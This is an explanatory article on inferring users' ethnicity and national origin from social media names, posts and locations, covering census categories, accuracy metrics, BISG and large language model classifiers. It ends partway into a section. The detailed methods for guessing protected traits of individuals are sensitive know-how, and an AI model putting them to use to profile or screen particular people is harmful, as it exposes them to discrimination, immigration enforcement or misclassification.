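# Inferring ethnicity and national origin from social media data: methods, errors and ethics

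## What is inferred, and how the guesses are scored

Software can guess a person's ethnicity, or the country they or their family come from, from the name, posts, friends and photographs on their social media account. Many platforms publish nothing about their users' ethnicity, so anyone who wants to know it has to guess. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) reviewed 91 papers on guessing users' age, gender or ethnicity in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* and found none on ethnicity from before 2010. The program that makes the guess, called a classifier, assigns each person to one of a fixed list of categories, often with a probability.

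Suppose a public account gives the name Nadia Khoury and the city Detroit, and its posts, mostly in English and some in Arabic, are about hospital shifts, hockey and a sister's wedding. A public health researcher studying attitudes to vaccines wants to know how many of the 50,000 users in a sample are Arab American, to compare groups or reweight the sample to match the population. An advertiser selling cheap calls to Lebanon wants likely buyers, and can use Arabic posts as a proxy for origin, meaning data that stands in for it because the two are correlated. The platform needs group estimates, which describe a population rather than label individuals, to audit whether it shows job adverts equally to Black, White and Asian users. An immigration agency wants to know which passport Nadia herself holds and whether she may stay.

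The researcher and the platform can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the totals are right. The advertiser loses a fraction of a cent on each mistake, while a mistake by the agency affects an individual. The four are also guessing different things.

### Seven answers for one person

Suppose Nadia's parents left Lebanon for Kuwait, where she was born, and later moved the family to Canada, where she became a citizen. She now works in Detroit on a temporary visa.

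| Category | Meaning | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Group in a classification such as the US census | White, under current census rules |
| Ethnicity | Group with shared ancestry, culture or language | Arab |
| Nationality | Citizenship | Canadian |
| Country of birth | Where the birth took place | Kuwait |
| National origin | Country a person or their family comes from | Lebanon |
| Migrant status | Whether a person lives outside their country of birth or nationality | Migrant |
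| Legal status | Whether the law allows them to live where they do | Lawful until the visa ends |

Race and ethnicity are the hardest pair to keep apart, and the US government has largely stopped separating them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal statistical standards, long used one question on Hispanic origin and another on race. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. OMB (2024) merged the questions, told agencies to treat the seven resulting categories alike, and described them as "sociopolitical constructs" that make no biological or genetic claim. Computer scientists have also tended to merge race and ethnicity. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, sort users into four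 exclusive groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and say they lack the data to handle smaller groups or people of mixed race. In this literature, "ethnicity" therefore includes race wherever the categories come from the US census.

National origin is a broad term in US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. Its regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Definition of national origin discrimination*, covers a worker's own place of origin, an ancestor's, and the "physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics" of an origin group. The EEOC pays particular attention to cases based on a person's name, or even a spouse's name. The place does not have to be a country, and the Commerce Department's *National Origin Discrimination* gives Kurdistan as an example. According to the EEOC's *National Origin Discrimination*, the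 protection also covers people who only appear to have a certain ethnic background. An employer who wrongly guessed from the account that Nadia was Iraqi, and rejected her for that reason, would still break the rule.

"Migrant" has no agreed meaning. The Migration Observatory's *Who counts as a migrant* lists three competing tests: foreign birth, foreign citizenship, and movement into a country, sometimes for as little as a month. Some counts also include UK-born children of foreign-born parents. Chetail (2025), in *Migrant*, proposes defining a migrant as a person who has crossed a border to live in a state other than that of their nationality. The framework that the United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed in 2021 avoids choosing between citizenship and country of birth by breaking figures down by both. Nadia meets all these tests today. If she becomes a US citizen, she will still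 be a migrant by country of birth but not by Chetail's definition, though her posts may not change.

Legal status is a separate matter. The 2020 census counted foreign citizens where they lived and slept most of the time, whether or not they were in the country lawfully, according to the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), which proposes changing that rule. A person's legal status can change overnight when a visa expires, and that change can't be inferred from their name or language.

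### Correct according to whom

Suppose a classifier labels a woman named Nadia as White. The label is wrong by her own account, because she writes "Arab" when a survey asks. A stranger who sees only her photograph might take her for Hispanic and also call the label wrong. But the label is correct by the Census Bureau's standard. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) explains that the Bureau classifies anyone who gives a Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian origin as White.

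Self-reported ethnicity is what a person says they are, perceived ethnicity is what an observer takes them to be, and officially assigned ethnicity is the category an authority puts them in. The official category can override the other two. According to *Differences in health behaviors and health outcomes*, a study of Arab Americans in California, the census has recoded people from "Other" to White because of their Middle Eastern or North African origin. Anyone testing a classifier has to choose one of these three as the correct answer, and the choice can change the result a lot. Meguerditchian, writing for the Pew Research Center, puts the Middle Eastern and North African population of the US in 2024 at 3.1 million by reported ancestry alone, and at 5.2 million when birthplace, language, family relationships and race are also counted. Software that found 4 million such people would be nearly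 a third too high by the first measure and almost a quarter too low by the second.

Self-reported ethnicity, which OMB wants agencies to use wherever possible, is a less reliable standard for scoring guesses than it seems, because people's answers depend on the form. *Depression and anxiety symptoms among Arab/Middle Eastern American college students* notes that most people of Middle Eastern or North African origin tick "White" when a survey has no category for them. When a survey does offer one, most Armenian, Somali and Sudanese respondents still don't choose it. In interviews for the 2024 revision of OMB's standards, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, though they had ticked both that and "Black" at recruitment. Testers also found that adding the words "Note, you may report more than one group" made people less likely to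 report more than one.

Some members of the public told OMB that observing ethnicity is not always a poor substitute for self-report, since it measures something different and bears on discrimination. That seems right. A landlord who turns Nadia away acts on what he sees or reads, so a researcher studying landlords needs a record of that. A health researcher matching a sample to census totals needs the answer Nadia would give on a census form.

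### Where the labels come from

Anyone who trains or tests a classifier needs accounts whose owners' ethnicity they already have on file. There are four usual suppliers.

Surveys that ask people directly for their ethnicity or national origin, along with their usernames, give the best labels, but they produce the fewest because each label costs money. In the survey sample that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used for testing, 3,572 Twitter accounts were still available, and only 3.6% of the owners, about 130 people, were Asian. Shared datasets also shrink over time because researchers are allowed to share only user ID numbers, so the data for an account is lost when its owner deletes it.

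A program can easily collect many self-descriptions by searching profiles for phrases such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy", but many profiles contain "black" or "white" for other reasons. Wood-Doughty and colleagues filtered out lists of colours, plurals such as "white people", stock phrases such as "black sheep", and quotations, which raised the share of genuine self-reports among the matches from 76.7% to 86.8%. Filtering does not address the possibility that people who announce their ethnicity differ from people who don't. The groups in this data behaved differently on Twitter, and the researchers could not tell how much of that came from ethnicity and how much from the decision to mention it.

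Crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, look at a profile and pick a category. Their labels record perceived ethnicity, whatever the dataset calls it. Studies usually support such labels by reporting how often the workers agree. Workers agreed about 80% of the time in one Twitter dataset, and another had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with a maximum of 1). Cesare and colleagues describe a study in which at least two out of three coders agreed on the race of 95.5% of 1,000 profile photos. This is a weak test, because with only two categories, at least two of the three coders would always agree. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, and nobody in that study checked them against what the account holders would have said.

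Official records cover nearly everyone but are seldom linked to a username. Researchers instead match a surname or a neighbourhood to census tables, which gives them a statistic about other people who share the name or the area. Even a record about the individual may have been filled in by somebody else, as in US death records, which often list Native Americans as White. The categories have also changed substantially since the first US census in 1790, as Mandapat (2025) shows in *Counting Race*, and they are still changing. OMB's 2024 standard adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, but OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans for it. The Census Bureau's 2026 proposal would bar questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The public filed nearly 150,000 comments before the 2 November deadline, most of them opposed, according to The Census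 Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). If the rule is adopted, methods that rely on census tables will have to use the 2020 figures or find a substitute.

### Scoring the guesses

Once there is an answer key, the guesses can be scored by counting. Suppose 10 of 100 people belong to a group, so the group's base rate (its share of the population) is 10%. A classifier labels 15 of the 100 as members.

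| | Labelled as member | Labelled as non-member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Non-members | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 people belong to a group, and a classifier labels 15 people as members, 6 of them correctly. It also correctly labels 81 people as non-members. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, (6 + 81) / 100 = 87%. Recall is the share of the group's members that the classifier finds, 6 / 10 = 60%. Precision is the share of people labelled as members who belong to the group, 6 / 15 = 40%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48, an average that is closer to the lower of the two.

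If 10% of the people in a sample belong to a group, a classifier with 87% accuracy is wrong about most of the people it labels as members. A program that labelled nobody as a member would be more accurate, at 90%.

Most classifiers give each person a score, and someone sets a threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". A lower threshold finds more members but also wrongly labels more non-members. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the area beneath a plot of recall against the share of non-members wrongly labelled, at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The table above contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs; if the member scored higher in 765 of them, the AUC would be 0.85. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

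Precision depends heavily on how rare the group is, but AUC does not. A classifier that finds 60% of a group's members and mislabels 10% of everyone else has a precision of 40% when 100 out of 1,000 people are members. If only 10 are members, it will find 6 of them and wrongly flag 99 other people, so its precision drops to under 6%.

An estimate of a group's size can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, because only the total matters. The classifier in the table puts the group at 15% of the population when the true share is 10%. If it had mislabelled 4 outsiders instead of 9, those errors would have cancelled out the 4 members it missed. The estimate would then have been exactly right, even though 4 of every 10 people labelled as members were not members. That could be good enough for a researcher, but not for the immigration agency described at the start of this section.

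A large majority group can also make accuracy misleading in real data. The survey sample that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used is 80.8% White, 9.5% Black, 6.1% Hispanic and 3.6% Asian, so a program that always answers "White" is 80.8% accurate. Its average F1 over the four groups is only 0.224, because it scores 0.894 for the White group (precision 0.808, recall 1) and 0 for each of the others. The classifier with the best F1 on this sample scored 0.460, but its accuracy was 78.4%, lower than the program's. On a version of the test with equal numbers from each group, the program's accuracy falls to 25% and its F1 to 0.100.

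These classifiers came before researchers began giving such tasks to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and follow instructions in plain language. The same arithmetic applies to LLMs, and it makes the older results hard to interpret. Cesare and colleagues put the average accuracy of the ethnicity studies they reviewed at 0.82. On a sample that is half White, that would be much better than labeling everyone White, but on one that is 80.8% White it would be about a point better. Eight of the twenty ethnicity studies in the review reported no performance score.

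## Inference from names

Most social media accounts show a name, which often indicates something about where a family comes from. The standard American method for estimating the probability of a person's ethnicity from their name is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the ethnic make-up of people with that surname with the ethnic make-up of the person's neighbourhood. Health researchers developed it for medical records that left out patients' ethnicity. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) describes its later use in studies of lending and voting and in Meta's advertising system. US agencies also relied partly on BISG in reaching a $98 million settlement with the lender Ally Financial over racially biased loans.

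### Combining a surname with a neighbourhood

BISG uses two tables from the US census. The surname table gives P(group | surname), the probability that a person with a given surname belongs to a given group. The other table counts each group's members in each small area. Dividing that count by the group's national total gives P(place | group), the share of the group that lives there. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) uses census blocks, though zip codes provide most of the benefit of adding location.

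The researcher wants P(group | surname, place). Bayes' rule gives:

P(group | surname, place) = P(surname, place | group) × P(group) / P(surname, place)

No census table contains the joint probability P(surname, place | group). BISG gets around this by assuming that surname and place are independent within each group. In other words, once you know a person's group, their surname gives no further clue to where they live. The joint probability then splits in two:

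P(surname, place | group) = P(surname | group) × P(place | group)

Bayes' rule for the surname alone says that P(surname | group) × P(group) equals P(group | surname) × P(surname). Putting both into the first equation gives:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) × P(surname) / P(surname, place)

The fraction at the end is the same for every group, so it can go, as long as the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

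P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose a country has only White and Black residents, and 60% of the people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that holds five times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. Multiplying the surname proportions by this ratio gives 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that this person is Black is 2.0 / 2.6, or 77%. If the neighbourhood instead holds five times as large a share of the White population as of the Black population, the products are 0.4 and 3.0, and the probability falls to 12%.

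A calculation that starts from the neighbourhood's ethnic make-up has to divide each group's share of the neighbourhood by its share of the country, as *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) does in its version of the formula. This step is easy to miss. If a sixth of the country is Black, the neighbourhood in the example is half Black, which is strong evidence that a resident is Black. But multiplying both sides by one half without the division leaves the answer at 40%, as if the address gave no information.

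BISG returns probabilities, and converting them to labels loses much of the information. If 100 people each have a 77% chance of being Black, labelling them all Black overcounts Black people by about 23. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) gave every voter in Florida's voter file the most likely label. Counting those labels made the White share 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. When they averaged the probabilities instead, the White share was 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low.

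### First names, rare names and missing groups

BISG gives the same score to two people called Johnson on the same street, even if one is Dyquavius and the other Susan. The usual remedy, which the economist Ioan Voicu published in 2018, also multiplies the score by P(first name | group). If a first name is three times as common among Black people as among White people, this raises the 77% in the example to 91% and the 12% to 29%. This version assumes that first name, surname and place are independent within each group. Dasanaike and Imai think this assumption is probably false, especially for Asian Americans, because Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese families each have their own first names as well as their own surnames.

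For years, data linking names to race and ethnicity were hard to find. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists 4,250 first names from mortgage applications, so it leaves out people who never applied for a mortgage. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman and colleagues) covers about 136,000 first names from voter files in six Southern states. The Census Bureau published its own first-name table only in April 2026, with 53,616 names, alongside a new table of 156,620 surnames.

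Both census tables leave out names with fewer than 100 holders, so they miss about 10% of the population. For someone with an unlisted surname, the usual software uses the national averages instead, so the surname drops out of the formula and the estimate depends only on the neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai found that this affects 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters in Florida and North Carolina, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. The national average can also be the wrong default for a particular dataset. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, a study of scientific authors, could not match 18.75% of its articles to a listed surname. Asian researchers are heavily over-represented among those authors, so filling the gaps with census averages would have undercounted them and overcounted Black and Hispanic authors.

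Dasanaike and Imai developed a way to predict ethnicity from surnames that the census never published. They used a text-embedding model to turn each name into a long list of numbers, with similar names getting similar lists, and trained a second model to predict ethnicity from those numbers. They trained their best version on the full names of two million voters in four Southern states. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a census tract's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0. Across all voters, it cut the error only from 4.5 points to 4.0, since BISG already handles common surnames fairly well.

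*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also points out that the census often undercounts minorities. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, if the census found no Asian residents on a block, P(place | Asian) is zero and a new resident called Nguyen gets a zero chance of being Asian. Kosuke Imai and two colleagues published a fully Bayesian version in 2022 that treats the census counts as noisy measurements of the true numbers, so a zero count no longer rules a group out.

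BISG can't estimate the probability that Nadia Khoury in Detroit is Arab, because its surname table has no Arab column. It can only estimate the probability that she is White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Chasalow and colleagues' method for groups missing from the table starts from a list of names typical of the group, which experts or an LLM can write. The list can't be used directly. For example, their LLM-written list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black.

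One method uses name lists only to sort names into clusters, then infers which groups the clusters belong to from the ethnic makeup of the places where the names occur. Suppose a cluster makes up 9.2% of the names in a town that is 90% group A and 10% group B, and 3.6% of the names in a town that is 20% A and 80% B. If x is the cluster's share of A's names and y its share of B's, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 9.2% and 0.2x + 0.8y = 3.6%, which gives x = 10% and y = 2%. These shares can go into Bayes' rule in place of the missing census table. The results came close to those of standard BISG on US voter files. The method also worked on the 1900 census, which counted Chinese and Japanese residents separately, and on Lebanon's voter register, which records religious sect. It still assumes that names and places are independent within each group.

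### Relatives live near each other

The weakest part of BISG is its assumption that surname and location are independent within a racial or ethnic group. Greengard and Gelman object that people tend to live near their relatives. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. So even among Asian Americans, a surname helps predict where a person lives.

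Suppose a surname has 1,000 holders, half in group A and half in group B. All 500 A holders live in one town, which is home to 1% of A and 1% of B. The B holders are distributed like the rest of B, so five of them live in the town. BISG gives each of the town's 505 holders a 50% chance of belonging to A, because the surname is evenly split and the town has equal shares of both groups, but 500 of them belong to A. It also gives a 50% chance to each of the 495 holders elsewhere, none of whom belong to A. BISG's national estimate of 500 A holders is correct, but it places about half of them outside the town.

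To measure the effect of the independence assumption, Greengard and Gelman calculated every input directly from the voter files, so the inputs were exact and the assumption was the remaining source of error. In Florida, BISG still underestimated the Hispanic population in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. It also underestimated the Asian and Pacific Islander population in 90% of counties, and because the errors mostly run in one direction, they don't cancel out across counties.

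Their fix, called raking, rescales the BISG estimates until they match two sets of known totals: the number of voters with each surname in each place, from the voter lists, and each group's share of the state's voters, from a national survey. In their tests on voters with known ethnicity, raking reduced the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida in 2020, and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. Dasanaike and Imai call this a partial relaxation of the assumption, which seems right. If the estimates already match the group totals, raking would leave everyone in the example above at 50%. Raking also requires totals that exist for voters but usually not for the users of a social network.

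### Learning from letters

BISG looks names up in a table. Facebook's researchers did something similar in 2010, when they used census data on names to estimate the ethnic make-up of the site's American users. Other classifiers split each name into short runs of letters and learn which runs are common in which group, so they can score a name that appears in no table. Surnames that end in "dez" are often Hispanic, for example, and those that start with "zh" are more likely to be Chinese.

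Such a program's predictions depend on the source of its labels. The widely used package ethnicolr is a neural network that reads a name one character at a time. It was trained on Florida's voter file, so it predicts the ethnicity that voters in one state report for themselves. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) puts its precision, averaged over the groups, at about 75%.

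NamePrism sorts names into 39 nationality groups. It first learns which names go together from 57 million contact lists, before using any labels. This works because people mostly write to others of their own background, so names in the same list tend to belong to the same group. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gives NamePrism's F1 score as 0.795.

A classifier for Russia uses profiles from VK, the country's largest social network. The researchers inferred ethnicity from the languages that users listed and the places where they had lived, and crowd workers then cleaned the labels, so the labels record perceived ethnicity. Its accuracy is 0.82 with 24 groups and 0.92 when the researchers merge them into 15, which makes the task easier but doesn't improve the classifier. In the Netherlands, Bas Hofstra and Niek de Schipper used official register data to find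 the most likely ethnicity for each first name. They applied the results to people's Facebook friends and carried the uncertainty of each guess through to their final estimates, which most studies of this kind don't do.

All of these programs predate the use of LLMs for the task, and they are no longer a good guide to what software can do.

### Asking a language model

An LLM needs no name table because its training text includes many names alongside nationalities, religions and ethnic labels. The most thorough test so far is in Dasanaike (2026), *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, which replaces the draft mentioned above. Dasanaike sampled 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, split equally among those who had identified themselves as White, Black, Hispanic and Asian at registration. Each LLM received a voter's full name and county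 and had to choose a category. The fairest comparison is with BISG supplemented with first and middle names, since the LLMs received those too.

Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash performed best of the six LLMs in this test. The table gives each method's recall for each group, in percent.

| | Gemini 3.0 Flash | BISG with first and middle names | BISG with surname only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Florida** | | | |
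| White | 88.4 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| Black | 81.7 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Hispanic | 92.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| Asian | 72.8 | 60.4 | 48.5 |
| All | 83.8 | 78.0 | 68.2 |
| **North Carolina** | | | |
| White | 84.4 | 92.9 | 85.0 |
| Black | 80.0 | 65.2 | 53.1 |
| Hispanic | 84.9 | 81.2 | 77.0 |
| Asian | 84.5 | 74.4 | 60.5 |
| All | 83.5 | 78.4 | 68.9 |

Gemini's lead comes from Black and Asian voters. It correctly identified a larger share of them than BISG with names did, by about 15 percentage points for Black voters and 10 to 12 for Asian voters, but a smaller share of White voters. The fully Bayesian version of BISG made no real difference here, possibly because whole counties rarely have the zero counts it was designed to fix. With first and middle names, it scored 77.6% in both states.

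Gemini's overall lead depends on the balanced samples. If the Florida recall figures held for Wood-Doughty and colleagues' mostly White Twitter sample, Gemini would label 87.4% of users correctly and BISG with names 88.2%. Gemini would still be the better choice for an auditor who needs to find Black users, but perhaps not for someone who only cares about the total number of correct labels.

Dasanaike also varied the model's input. In Florida, Gemini scored 69.7% from the surname alone, 76.0% from surname and county, and 82.8% from the full name. Adding the county to the full name raised the score by only one percentage point. This matters for social media, where an account often shows a full name but no usable address, and BISG can't run without a location.

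A wider comparison tested 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four states. At their lowest reasoning settings, 30 of the models beat standard BISG in all four states. Only one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, beat BISG with names in all four. The best models with downloadable weights came close to it, but no model with fewer than 100 billion parameters beat it in any state. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state.

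More reasoning sometimes made models much less accurate. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly. At the high setting, it labelled 91% of them White, though only a quarter were, and its accuracy fell to 33%. Three other OpenAI models lost 12 to 13 points in the same way, while Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.5 gained about two. Dasanaike attributes the failures to over-predicting the majority group. Extra reasoning may push the models towards the base rate, since White is a sensible guess for an American with an ambiguous name. A model's general ability is a poor guide to its accuracy on this task, so anyone who plans to use one should test it on labelled names first.

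GPT-4o's accuracy on the same 2,000 voters also varied with the wording of the request, from 7.2% to 76.5% across six versions, mainly because it often refused or gave an answer that was not on the list.

### Has the model simply seen these people before?

Voter files are public in some states, so an LLM's training data might have included the answers. Dasanaike checked for this by comparing four states. North Carolina's file is a free download, Florida's is available on request, and Alabama's and South Carolina's have never been online. The LLMs outperformed standard BISG in all four. Dasanaike also tested Gemini on invented voters, each made by combining one person's first and middle names with the surname of another person in the same group. Gemini scored about as well on these as on real voters. In North Carolina, it classified 84.5% of the invented names correctly and 82.0% of the real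 ones.

Gemini's results on rare surnames also suggest that it does not rely on memory, since a model that did should do worst on the rarest names. When a surname was missing from the census list, Gemini's accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 42.9% for standard BISG.

The remaining check compares voters by when they registered. Gemini was right about 81.8% of those who first registered in 2025, after its training data was collected, and 84.5% of those who had registered by 2010. Dasanaike rightly says that the gap is within sampling error, but with 400 people in each group, the test could easily miss a real drop in accuracy of up to about five points.

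Gemini correctly classified 90.4% of 1,000 local elected officials when given each official's name and city, compared with 84.5% for BISG and 88.8% for an earlier method that combined names with photographs. Without the city, its accuracy fell to 81.4%, a much larger drop than for ordinary voters. A name and a city are often enough to identify a councillor, so the model may be recalling some of these people. Dasanaike doubts that recall explains the result, because Gemini's lead over BISG is smaller for officials than for voters. Still, the voter results seem a safer guide to how well an LLM would do on a private person's account.

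### Sects in Lebanon, castes in India

The same approach works in countries that have no table of surnames by group. Lebanon's voter register, which is not easily available online, records each voter's religious sect. Dasanaike sampled 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Gemini identified the correct sect for 66.5% of voters, and the other models for between 44.6% and 55.5%. Gemini identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names are hard to tell from those of Greek Orthodox families. A version of BISG with surname tables built from the register reached about 63%, though no outside researcher would have such tables.

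In India, some seats in parliament are reserved for members of the Scheduled Castes (historically the most disadvantaged castes) or the Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities), so the seat shows which group the member belongs to. Gemini correctly identified the group of 99.2% of the 131 members elected to these seats in 2024. This test overstates Gemini's general accuracy because it has only two possible answers and the people are well known. When Gemini had to choose among four caste categories, its accuracy was 75.3% on land records from Bihar, where many surnames are caste names, and 57.7% on village heads in Rajasthan, where they often aren't.

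Researchers working in a new country usually have no labelled data to test a model against. Dasanaike suggests running several models and measuring how often they agree. Across eight datasets, ranking the datasets by agreement among three models gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.98). Low agreement can therefore warn of low accuracy, but the agreement rate is not a measure of accuracy. In Florida, the models agreed 86.4% of the time but were right 75.2% of the time, so they shared some mistakes.

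### Nationality from a name

Nationality is harder to infer because there are many more possible answers. Inoshita tested methods on about 7,500 names in the Latin alphabet, covering 99 nationalities. The best conventional classifier, a simple one that counts sequences of one to four letters, was right 48.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, reached 77.6% when asked to check its own first answer. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 70.9%, from 75.9% with a plain question.

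Some of the model's errors reflect problems with the labels. Its most common mistakes were to call English people British, Tamils Indian, and Welsh people British. The list of "nationalities" includes several ethnic groups, so an answer can give the right citizenship and still count as wrong. The dataset also lists Santokh Singh Matharu as Kenyan, but the model answered Indian, which may well be the family's origin.

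The LLM in Inoshita's study makes far fewer mistakes about nationality than XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, but its wrong guesses fall in the right region about as often. It got the region right for 788 of the 1,831 names whose nationality it got wrong, or 43%, compared with 41% for XLM-RoBERTa. Inoshita argues that when LLMs are wrong they tend to pick a neighbouring country, while older programs tend to pick one on another continent. The evidence offered is that the LLM got the region right in 86.2% of cases, but that figure includes all the names whose nationality it got right.

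A second study, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), raised accuracy to 81.7% on the same data. Its program prompts the model to name up to eight well-known people with the same or a similar name, then takes the most common nationality among them. Without this recall step, accuracy fell by about six points. The model named at least one such person for about 82% of the names. If a name in the test belongs to a famous person, the program may simply be identifying that person, so the score probably overstates its accuracy for users nobody has written about.

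### The ceiling on what names can tell

Even the best model can't exceed the accuracy that names allow. If 60% of the people with a certain name belong to one group, a model that sees only the name can classify at most 60% of them correctly. For a whole population, the limit is the largest group's share for each name, averaged over everyone.

The limit on accuracy is lowest where groups share naming customs. Black and White Americans have many surnames in common, so BISG relies heavily on address to identify Black people and more often mislabels those in richer areas as White. Lee is common in Korea, China and English-speaking countries. Many Indigenous people in Chile and Costa Rica have Spanish names.

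When a name is ambiguous, models tend to pick the largest group, which can distort group estimates as well as individual labels. Dasanaike had Gemini classify names from national voter rolls and compared the totals with official figures. In India, where names often signal religion, the estimate for Muslims was close, at 13.9% against a census figure of 14.2%. In Chile, Gemini put the Mapuche, the largest Indigenous group, at 4.0% of the population instead of 9.9%, and in Costa Rica it put Indigenous people at 0.2% instead of 2.4%. In Uganda, it overestimated the largest group, the Baganda, at 24.7% instead of 16.5%.

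Names also change, or pass to people outside the group. If Nadia Khoury marries a man called Murphy and takes his surname, every method described here loses its best evidence of her ancestry. A child adopted from Korea by a family called Olsen will probably have a Norwegian surname and perhaps an English first name, and most classifiers would label the child White. Inoshita lists migration and international marriage among the reasons names are becoming a weaker guide to nationality. Social media users also choose what to display, and some choose a nickname or only a first name.

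A name also doesn't show when a person's family migrated. Nadia would have the surname Khoury whether she arrived in Detroit last month or her great-grandparents arrived in 1920.

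## Inference from what people write

Posts can reveal ethnicity or national origin when a name does not. Someone posting under a nickname may still mention a grandmother's village or a visa renewal, and a woman who takes her husband's surname usually keeps writing about the same family. Until about 2023, programs that guessed ethnicity from posts mostly counted words and compared the counts with those of people whose ethnicity was known. An LLM can read a person's whole posting history and reason from it without labelled examples.

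### Signals in the text

The clearest signal is self-description, such as "Black woman" in a profile or "we Lebanese" in a post. Many users never describe themselves this way, so classifiers also use indirect signals. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, measured these for American Twitter users. They paid people to complete surveys that asked for their ethnicity and username, then downloaded up to 3,200 of each user's latest tweets. They grouped words that appear in similar contexts and calculated how strongly each word group was associated with each ethnicity, controlling for age, gender, education and income.

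| Users | Some of the words that set them apart |
|---|---|
| Black | Spellings that follow speech ("talkin", "naw", "bout"); words for other people ("sis", "lil") |
| Hispanic | Spanish words; Latin American countries; US cities with Spanish names |
| Asian | Words from Asian languages; Asian places; cricket; short spellings such as "rly" |
| White | Words for time ("weeks", "ago"); superlatives; words for resting ("couch", "blanket") |

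All of these signals are weak, so a classifier has to combine thousands like them. The strongest correlation, between using slang and being Black, is 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so slang accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). No word group reaches 0.15 for any of the other three ethnicities.

Dialect is the strongest signal, but its use varies within a group. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar point out that many Black Americans don't write in African American English, and that its use is linked to lower income and education. Topics are a weaker signal. The researchers cite a marketing survey in which White Americans preferred ice hockey. A classifier that had learned this would treat Nadia Khoury's posts about hockey as evidence that she is White, which is how the census would classify her but not how she describes herself.

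The languages people write in and the places they mention are stronger evidence of origin, but they often point to a region rather than a country. Someone who posts in Arabic could have origins in any of more than twenty countries. Mentions of holidays are ambiguous too. A post about Lunar New Year could come from someone with Chinese, Korean or Vietnamese family, or from someone with no such background who went to a parade.

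LLMs seem to make similar associations between places and groups. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) lists the words most closely tied to the internal components that LLMs use for the category "Black or African American". They include Mississippi, Memphis, Louisiana, Jamaica, Haiti, Ghana and Nigeria. A model that links all these places to one category may have trouble distinguishing Black families who have lived in Louisiana for two centuries from recent Nigerian immigrants.

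Word choice carries some information even without spelling cues. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave LLMs transcripts of two podcast speakers at a time and asked how likely the two were to share an accent, classed as North American or other. The models did better than chance. The accent labels came from software that analysed the recordings. In a check of 50 recordings, it matched the majority of human listeners 88% of the time, so some labels were probably wrong. People writing in a second language may also carry over habits from their first, and some programs use these habits to guess country of origin.

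Many of these signals go out of date. In 2018, one of the words that counted most towards "Black" was "trayvon", after Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager shot dead in Florida in 2012. In the data of Wood-Doughty and colleagues, "realdonaldtrump" was among the words that distinguished White users, and "justinbieber" was among those that distinguished Hispanic users. A classifier trained on such words becomes less accurate as the news changes, which is one reason Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted a dataset that anyone could collect again.

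### Building a classifier from profile descriptions

Their study is outdated as a guide to what software can do, but it still matters because most of the LLM studies that followed did not test ethnicity.

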